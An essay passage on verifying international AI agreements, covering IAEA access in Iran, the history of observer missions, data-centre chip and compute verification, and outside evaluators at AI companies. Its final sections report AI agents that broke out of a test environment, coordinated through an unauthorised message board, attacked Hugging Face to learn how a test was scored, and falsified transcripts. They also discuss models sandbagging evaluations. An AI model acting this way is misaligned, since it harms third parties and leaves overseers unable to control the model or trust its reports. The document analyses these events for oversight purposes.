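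IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but inspectors had entered only the Bushehr power plant that quarter. They could not state the size or location of the uranium stockpile, which before the attacks had included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency's standard calls for checking such material every month. Inspectors also did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant was.

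Later that month the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume under a preliminary peace deal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but they did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against and hold vetoes on the Council, so action there is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. Four days later Grossi told the board that the quarter's only inspections had again been at Bushehr, according to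 Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief argued that the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Iran's refusal is partly understandable. The deputy minister said the agency probably wanted the inspections to assess how well American weapons had worked, and a visit to a bombed plant would show an attacker what had survived. Iran may also be hiding uranium, and its refusal is consistent with either explanation.

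### Four kinds of consent

A host can consent to a mission's entry, to each visit, to publication of the findings and to renewal. Diplomats often negotiate these together, but a treaty can settle some of them in advance much more firmly than others.

A treaty can permanently settle the legal right of entry, as nuclear safeguards agreements do, but it cannot force the host to let inspectors in. The right still has some value, because a host that refuses must publicly break an agreement, and a board can formally find it in breach. Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement still gives the International Atomic Energy Agency grounds to demand access every quarter. The UN Emergency Force (UNEF) had no comparable right once Egypt withdrew its consent.

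Hosts tend to push back on consent to each visit, since they can narrow it without renouncing anything. In August 2025 Iran proposed that the agency submit its inspection requests for undamaged sites "on a case by case basis". The agency replied that it would continue to give advance notice. A host that receives notice must break a rule to keep inspectors out, but it can simply refuse a request. Iran also withdrew its approval of two experienced inspectors who had mistakenly taken pages describing a plant to Vienna, which the agency considered unjustified. A treaty can settle much of this in advance with a schedule of visits, a notice period and a list of inspectors approved long before any dispute. It also needs an exception for genuine danger, which a host at war will use.

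Of the four, **publication** is the easiest to settle in advance, because the findings leave the country with the inspectors. The IAEA's board released the June 2026 report on Iran six days after its date, and Iran had no veto over the release. In Hebron the parties agreed on the opposite rule. The Ukraine mission published for eight years, and the Hebron mission ended despite being quieter, though governments still have reason to worry that a mission that publicly embarrasses its host will not last. A compromise might be to keep findings private but publish the number of visits the host refused. For data centres, that figure would reveal almost no commercial or military secrets.

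Drafters choose what happens if the parties fail to agree on renewal. The missions in Hebron and Ukraine ended for lack of agreement, whereas the Korean armistice and the safeguards agreements continue by default. Article IV of the 1979 Egypt-Israel peace treaty, apparently written with 1967 in mind, forbids either party to ask UN observers to leave unless the Security Council approves, with all five permanent members in favour. Those observers never came, so the clause has never been tested as intended.

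A government may reject an open-ended mandate and accept observers only because it can remove them within a few months, as Israel perhaps did in 1994. Missions with short mandates can still last a long time. The Security Council has renewed the mandate of the UN force on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, roughly every six months since 1974. A renewal date lets a dissatisfied party leave easily and lawfully, but it doesn't cause the dissatisfaction.

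### What changes with only two parties

When a mission has only two parties, they can change its job by mutual agreement without telling anyone else, and no third member has to worry about the precedent. The Hebron agreement let the two sides alter the mission's scope by consent, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, and Egypt and Israel have also agreed to let more Egyptian forces into Sinai. By contrast, changing the Ukraine mission's mandate required the agreement of 57 governments.

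The IAEA has far more members than any of these missions, but when it needed new procedures quickly, it negotiated them with Iran alone. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed the Cairo agreement less than four weeks after Iran sent its first draft. Iran unilaterally ended the agreement by letter 72 days after the signing.

Having only two parties allows a mission to change quickly, but also to end suddenly. Both parties must agree to every decision, so no majority can continue the mission against one party's wishes. UN News' *UN chief hopes for new agreement after Israel concludes international observation mission* reports that the UN Secretary-General hoped for a new agreement after Israel refused to renew the observation mission in 2019, but he could not put the matter to a vote. The United States, which might have pressed Israel, backed its decision.

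More members help only if they can act without unanimity, and even then the help is limited. The Ukraine mission required unanimity, so Russia could end it against the wishes of nearly every other member. In the IAEA's board, a majority could outvote Iran's supporters, so Iran could not block the accusation against it or abolish the agency. But inspectors still could not enter the bombed enrichment plants after the vote. A large institution can keep its staff, records and legal claim ready in case a host relents. Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 partly because the agency still existed to send them.

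This suggests that a US–China agreement on AI should make technical procedures easy to change by mutual consent and the mission itself hard to end. For example, it could let the two governments revise a compute threshold whenever both sign the change, but require either one to give a year's notice before withdrawing. The notice period would give the other government time to decide what to do before its own obligations ended, though it would not guarantee the mission access in the meantime.

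### Expulsion as a warning

Defenders of weak observer missions often say that expulsion is useful in itself. Observers cannot stop a violation, they say, but a government planning one has to expel them first, and everyone will notice.

An expulsion is stronger evidence of a planned violation when innocent hosts rarely expel observers. In an invented example, 5% of hosts are planning a serious violation, and 60% of those would expel their observers beforehand. If only 2% of innocent hosts would do the same, an expulsion raises the probability of a planned violation from 5% to 61%. If 20% of innocent hosts would, perhaps because they resent a report or want something to bargain with, the probability rises only to 14%. Expulsion therefore has to carry a penalty, such as lost aid or trade, so that a host with nothing to hide will put up with irritating inspectors.

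North Korea is the best case for the argument that expelling inspectors warns of a nuclear test. It expelled them in December 2002, almost four years before its first test in October 2006, and again in April 2009, the month before its second. After the first expulsion, the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

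Egypt's expulsion of the UN force in 1967 was an equally strong warning, but it was harder to interpret. U Thant told Egypt in writing that the withdrawal "may have grave implications for peace", and he was right. Egypt's troops were already visibly on the move, however, so the expulsion added little information. It also helped create the danger by removing the buffer between the armies. Anyone who took it as proof that Egypt was about to attack would have been wrong, because Israel struck first. UN observers elsewhere on the lines had reported no worrying troop movements, but their reports made no difference to Egypt's government.

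In the other cases, the end of a mission revealed less about the host's plans. Israel's dislike of the Hebron mission is enough to explain its decision, which revealed no hidden plan. Russia let the Ukraine mission lapse five weeks after invading, too late to serve as a warning. In September 2021, it had also refused to extend a smaller OSCE mission that watched two checkpoints on the Russian side of the border. Few governments treated that closure as a sign of war, although it looks like a warning now, and very little traffic that mattered passed through the checkpoints.

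Continuing to refuse inspections does Iran little further harm, because UN sanctions had already returned in 2025 and the United States and Israel had already bombed its nuclear plants. The refusal is also weak evidence about a weapons programme. Grossi said in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. Most of what the agency knows about closed sites comes from commercial satellite images, which do not require Iran's consent. In early 2026 those images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

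Hosts also seldom need to expel inspectors, because they can restrict access instead. Inspectors in Korea were seeing little in the north two years before inspections stopped, and Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to the IAEA in February 2021, more than four years before the first attacks. A party that waits for a formal expulsion will usually wait too long, and would do better to agree beforehand on how to respond to smaller refusals. If a host turned inspectors away from a data centre twice in a row, for instance, the other side might gain the right to suspend one of its own obligations. But the UN Command's 1957 decision shows that releasing one side from a limit can leave both sides worse off.

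### The limits of a small set of cases

Six missions, or seven with the MFO, are too few to estimate how long a mission lasts under a given rule. They also differ in nearly every other way. UNEF was a buffer of more than 3,000 troops, the Hebron mission had a few dozen civilians, and the IAEA measures nuclear material. Only the MFO and the Hebron mission had exactly two parties, each free to end the mission. Of those two, only the MFO survives, and an ally pays for it.

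Missions that end dramatically get the most attention. Thousands of routine nuclear inspections take place each year in countries that have never turned an inspector away, and hardly anyone writes about them. A list made up largely of failures therefore makes host consent look more fragile than it usually is. A mission that reports in private, however, can look successful when its observers have merely stopped finding problems or stopped looking.

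Governments ask for observers where they fear war, so a mission's collapse just before a war may not have helped cause it. Governments also accept observers where they already want peace, which makes the missions that last look more effective than they are. There is no way to test whether UN posts on the Israeli side of the line would have changed what happened in 1967.

The hosts of all these missions consented at the start, so the set excludes missions that governments refused. Those refusals may be the better guide to AI agreements, because neither the United States nor China has yet let the other's observers, or neutral ones, into its large data centres to check an agreement.

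## What inspectors could verify at AI data centres

With the host's full consent, inspectors at an AI data centre could establish fairly reliably that the declared chips are there. They would find it harder to tell whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, and harder still to measure the size of a training run. Nobody has a dependable way to establish that a model is safe.

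In a hypothetical case, a state declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and promises that no training run will use more than 10²⁵ operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly that figure for the most powerful models of 2024. An inspectorate sends a team to check compliance over the past 90 days.

### Declaring and counting the chips

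Inspection starts with a declaration, which proves nothing by itself but gives inspectors specific statements to test. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, bases this on nuclear safeguards, under which a facility sends the International Atomic Energy Agency an itemised list of its nuclear material. The AI version would be a confidential list of the chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment at a site. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no body has the power to demand it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would add a registry that owners update whenever they sell or move a chip, and a log of what the chips did.

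Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If 200 of a data centre's 20,000 listed chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 are missing, the chance drops to 26%. The inspectors have to pick the sample themselves and confirm that each chip is the one on the list. Serial numbers are easy to fake. A better check uses a secret key stored inside each chip, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state.

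After the team leaves, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved the chips. If the host won't admit a team, an auditor can direct staff around the building by live video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this for checking that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be, and suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for wider AI agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers physical inspection ready to use today, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

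Inspectors can use the count to confirm that the declared chips were present that day, but not to learn what those chips have been used for or whether there are other chips elsewhere.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors could start with electricity use. Wasil and colleagues think they could roughly estimate the number of operations performed at a site from the total energy it receives, though only well enough to catch large violations. A site that draws almost no power isn't training a large model, but high power use doesn't show whether a site is training models or serving customers.

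Finer measurements may distinguish training from inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Two other research teams had already fitted software to labelled examples of training and inference, which told them apart with 97% and 98% accuracy. But detection fell as low as 43% for some disguises that were not in the examples. Kimpson instead fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would trigger an alarm. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

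These results are good, but the test was easy. The AI model on the chip had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on clean recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, so they will notice the problem. If the operator contaminates the recordings with training, the monitor can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test the monitor by running a known training job, but this exposes only some of the faults.

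The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of the 20,000 chips did the same, the inspectorate would get about 55,000 false alarms a day, compared with about 200 alarms a day from the sensors in the Sinai passes. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work.

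Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do, so that there is less to detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, whereas a thousand-word answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. The slow connections would therefore let pods send answers to customers but prevent them from exchanging the corrections needed to train a model together.

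Inspectors could verify limits on connection speed by checking the network equipment on site and leaving cameras pointed at it, without reading any of the operator's code. Slow connections would also hamper permitted work with images and video. The limits will stop working if developers learn to train models with much less communication.

### Measuring a training run

A small experiment and an illegal run can look identical on any one chip. To tell them apart, inspectors have to add up the work of all the chips, a method known as compute accounting. The operator shows what the chips were used for until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for an illegal run.

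Over 90 days, the 20,000 chips supply 43.2 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 16% of the total. Inspectors who can account for more than 84% of the chip-hours can therefore rule out an illegal run at this site. But developers can split a run between sites. If the state has ten data centres of this size, inspectors can rule out a split run only if the unexplained share of chip-hours averages less than 1.6% across them.

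To account for the computing hours, inspectors need to know that the operator's logs are accurate. A full log of a training run includes the data, the settings and copies of the model's weights saved during the run. Inspectors could pick a few segments of the run at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match the log. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run.

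Scher and Thiergart point out two weaknesses. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an operator might hide other work in the difference. Re-running the work on trusted computers also exposes the operator's code and weights to them, so those computers would have to be secure enough to protect secrets that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

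After a clean visit, the team might report that every sampled chip was in place, the re-run segments matched the logs, and 97% of the chip-hours were accounted for. That would be enough for one site, but if ten sites each had 3% unaccounted for, the total would be nearly twice what an illegal run needs. If only 80% were accounted for at one site, the team would have found a gap but not a violation, and the parties would need to discuss it before anyone made an accusation.

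### Whether the model is dangerous

A training run that stays under the compute limit can still produce a dangerous model. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and developers can make a model considerably more capable after the main training run, including by giving it more compute when it is in use. Scher and Thiergart use training compute as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't yet understand the danger well enough to measure it directly.

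Inspectors could instead test the model itself, for example to measure how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. They would need to know that the model they test is the one the company deploys. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only approved code, could produce a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and another at deployment. If the fingerprints match, the model is the same. Engineers mostly understand how to do this, although current chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

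The bigger problem is that a test may miss some of what a model can do. If a model helps with a weapon, the inspectors know it can. If it doesn't, they may have asked the wrong questions, the developer may have trained it to underperform, or the model may have underperformed of its own accord. Scher and Thiergart suspect that it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do. The 2026 *Summary* of their work by MIRI, the research institute where they worked, says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Outside evaluators with continuing access to a company could probably test its models more deeply than a visiting team.

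### Managed access

No host would let inspectors see everything, so the usual compromise is managed access, in which inspectors see enough to answer an agreed question while the host shields unrelated secrets. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and may limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it concealed is innocent. These rules have had little practical testing because no state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

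At the invented data centre, the host could cover its screens and let the inspectors choose which racks to open. The trusted computers could report only "match" or "no match" for each stretch they re-run. Amodo, a verification company, calls this principle structured transparency. The parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and the operator withholds the weights, the training and customer data, and unrelated details of the building.

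*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI system could screen all the code at a high-risk organisation and tell inspectors only about apparent violations. The inspectors would then have to trust that the system saw all the code, screened it well and was not tricked. A less technical option is to let people read the code but limit what they can pass on. Scher and Thiergart mention neutral inspectors who live at the site and have little contact with their home countries. They also urge states to build AI data centres away from military bases and ordinary computing, so that there are fewer unrelated secrets to protect.

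Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That may be right in principle, but measures that protect an honest host's secrets also help a dishonest host hide violations. Inspectors can struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code running on the chips.

### Checking what leaves, as at Votkinsk

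Under a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, the United States monitored a Soviet missile factory without full access to the inside. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a stage resembling one of the SS-20's. The factory, at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and went on assembling SS-25s. From 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside it, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American rocket-motor plant in Utah. This was party-on-party inspection, in which each side used its own staff.

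The inspectors patrolled the fence and watched the gate. Any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave through a single exit, where they could measure it and, if it was large enough, check the load. Eight times a year, they could have a missile canister opened. They had no right to walk through the assembly halls, but they didn't need one because the Soviet army couldn't use a missile that never left the plant.

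Inspectors could monitor AI chips in much the same way, by watching the doors of a data centre and checking large deliveries and removals. This would stop a host from quietly moving chips to a secret site. Scher and Thiergart rate it as highly feasible within two years, citing the rules of a later US–Soviet treaty, START.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive that a person could carry in a pocket. It could also be sent out by cable, which would take 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second or about 12 days at a megabyte a second. A cap on outgoing traffic would therefore help, at least at a site with few outside customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* focuses on the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, the equivalent of the gate at Votkinsk. It proposes taking digital fingerprints of everything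 that passes through, so that a verifier can later check the operator's records against them.

The comparison fails because a company could use an illegal model without taking it out of the data centre. It could use the model to write software or design the next model, and only the results would leave. Monitoring the exits could help show that chips and weights are still inside, but not that a training run there was legal.

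### Choosing which sites to visit

A large country would have more sites than an inspectorate could visit at once. Suppose it declares 40, two of them are in violation, and inspectors visit 10 chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one violator is

1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39) ≈ 44%

Four independent rounds raise this chance to about 90% if the violation continues throughout and inspectors recognise it when they reach the site. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is about 24% per round and 66% over four rounds. Under the invented payoffs in the first section's deterrence example, a 24% detection rate would be enough to deter a violation if there were no false alarms, but not if the false-alarm rate were 10%.

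An illegal training run may also last only three months, so inspectors who visit quarterly might get only one chance to find it in progress. Trustworthy logs would help a lot, because a team that arrived in December could still find a run that ended in August. Wasil and colleagues think visits to data centres probably won't reveal illegal training unless the chips log their own activity.

Inspectors could visit the largest sites more often or follow up on tips, rather than choosing sites purely at random. But random visits only cover declared sites, so even a large number of them would miss an undeclared site, which a government planning a serious violation has good reason to use.

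For that reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, while a hidden data centre can look like any other industrial building. They think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Tracking new chips would help less with those already sold, including the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI could not trace to any owner.

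### What works now and what needs research

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of techniques. They rated a technique "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if it still needed some invention that fewer than 200 experts could probably complete in a year.

| Technique | What it could show | Rating and time needed | What inspectors with more access could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
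| Chip registry and on-site count | Declared chips are present | High, under 1 year | Already depends on access |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | High, 2–4 years | Count the chips and install cameras |
| Slow connections between pods | Chips can't join a large training run | High, under 1 year | Already depends on access |
| Recorded signatures of permitted work | Chips are doing only that work | High, under 2 years | Read the code |
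| Re-running parts of the logs | The logs are true | Medium, 1–5 years | Read the code and the logs |
| Tamper-proof monitor beside each chip | What the chip is doing, and with which other chips | Medium, 2–5 years | Read the code and install cameras |
| Sealed testing on the chip | The tested model is the deployed one | Medium, 1–4 years | Watch the company run the tests |

The right-hand column shows why Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification even though most of their techniques aren't ready. People in the building can make up for missing technology, but the host has to let them see more. Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will like that of the United States after the September 2001 attacks, but worldwide. In November 2024 they thought recorded signatures would take less than two years. Two years later, Kimpson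 could find no earlier experiment that had tried such a check with sensors outside the chip.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and describe six layers of verification:

1. security features built into the chips
2. taps on the network between chips
3. sensors that measure things like power use
4. whistleblower programmes
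5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

The six-layer verification proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. According to the proposal, each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully built. The last three layers could start soon with little preparation, though nobody knows how effective they would be. The first three can probably be circumvented until much more research is done.

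Some of the layers could fail together, although Baker and colleagues call them largely independent. A government that can keep its engineers loyal and quiet defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The network taps and the sensors would send their data to trusted computers for analysis, so a flaw in those computers would weaken both.

Harack and colleagues assume harder conditions: developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve fast, and inspectors must check even computing done for armies and intelligence agencies. Under those conditions, they judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have vetted. MIRI's view that in-person inspections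 could begin almost immediately is compatible with this, because MIRI means counting chips and installing cameras, while Harack and colleagues mean checking what the chips compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an audit scale whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The scale's designers consider that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Designs for a complete verification system are also at an early stage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches one that rival states could add to existing data centres, and asks specialists to identify its flaws.

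The pilots under way in 2026 are small. Amodo is building a system for re-running logged work on one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial at a government-funded research institute, on two servers with 16 H100 chips in total. The system being tested is meant to check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute will attack it using a plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. Both companies sell or develop this technology, so the independent attacks are the most valuable part of Lucid's trial.

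Lucid Computing aims to estimate compute from power readings to within 10%. At the hypothetical data centre, a 10% error would be 4.3 million chip-hours over 90 days, more than half of what an illegal run needs. The company says that the system is not treaty-grade and can't verify anything about undeclared chips, and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's assessment that, across the wider field, physical security and audits are behind schedule and nobody has begun testing the re-running systems by attacking them.

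## Outside evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

Counting every chip in a data centre doesn't show whether the company tests its models as carefully as it claims. Someone has to read the test results, question the engineers and see what managers do with the answers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed letting outsiders do this permanently. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted some outsiders, on very different terms.

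### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wants each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and a pace of development, and democracies to seek a wider arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. An agreement between companies is harder, partly because it would need an antitrust exemption from the US government, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

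The evaluators would verify that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. They would look at the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Infobae reports that he wants evaluators to have a desk, a badge, a company computer and much the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

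Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees inside some banks. The comparison makes his plan look a bit stronger than it is, because Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them, while a bank can't remove its supervisors, who work for the state.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised that his company would also give evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

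### What the two companies had arranged by December

Anthropic was the first AI company to give outside evaluators employee-like access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of an internal risk team, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

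Not every evaluator at Anthropic gets these terms. The company is developing three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

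OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of what OpenAI and the evaluators published about them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

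The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether hard tests bring it out, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from their reasoning. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

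The rules on talking to employees are much tighter. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches the Apollo team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. Requiring corroboration is sensible because office gossip is often wrong. But an engineer who wants to report that the company skipped a test will probably not do so if OpenAI must be told before the conversation.

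Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluation team.

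This isn't the employee-level access Altman promised. A bigger problem for verification is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. They are worthwhile studies of how models behave, but a rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI was keeping a promise.

### What METR could see after the Hugging Face attack

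The most detailed example of outsiders working inside an AI company predates both programmes. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. During the test, the AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate what the agents had done and why.

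Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' terms in unusual detail. They had seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI, and planned to spend two days at the company. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The day before the agreement, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, which The Decoder summarises. OpenAI provided much of what was on the list.

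| What METR said it would need | What it got in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model that did most of the damage |
| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

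OpenAI said it had also closed the unreleased model to its own researchers. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the model to see when it would misbehave again.

The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had test tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

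The return visits made these findings much stronger. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check could not find messages that agents had sent elsewhere, and the investigators knew there were some.

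Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read them all, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted an agent's view of its own conduct too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had falsified as experiments. These falsifications looked obvious, but more skilful ones might have been missed.

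Evaluators of future incidents will probably face the same problem on a larger scale. They could reduce it by using another company's model to read the transcripts, though the company under review may not want a competitor's model to read its secrets.

### How OpenAI's own account compares

OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their remit did not include checking it.

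The two accounts agree on the main points. They date the message board used in the attack to 8 July, attribute most of the activity to the unreleased model, and treat the attack as a by-product of agents trying to pass a test.

OpenAI also covers the damage and its own slow response, neither of which it had asked the investigators to examine. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar test, but they advised that it did not need to stop. Testing paused after the agents caused an outage in early July, then resumed on 7 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity from the attack itself only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before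 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The investigators can support a small part of this history of missed warnings, because several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. The rest relies on the word of OpenAI and of outside advisers it engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike. The account is probably true, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but it may leave out other failures.

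The investigators also did not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The claim is unproven, but if the case goes ahead, the state can ask a court to make OpenAI hand over internal documents, which no invited evaluator can do.

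### Voluntary access and legal duties

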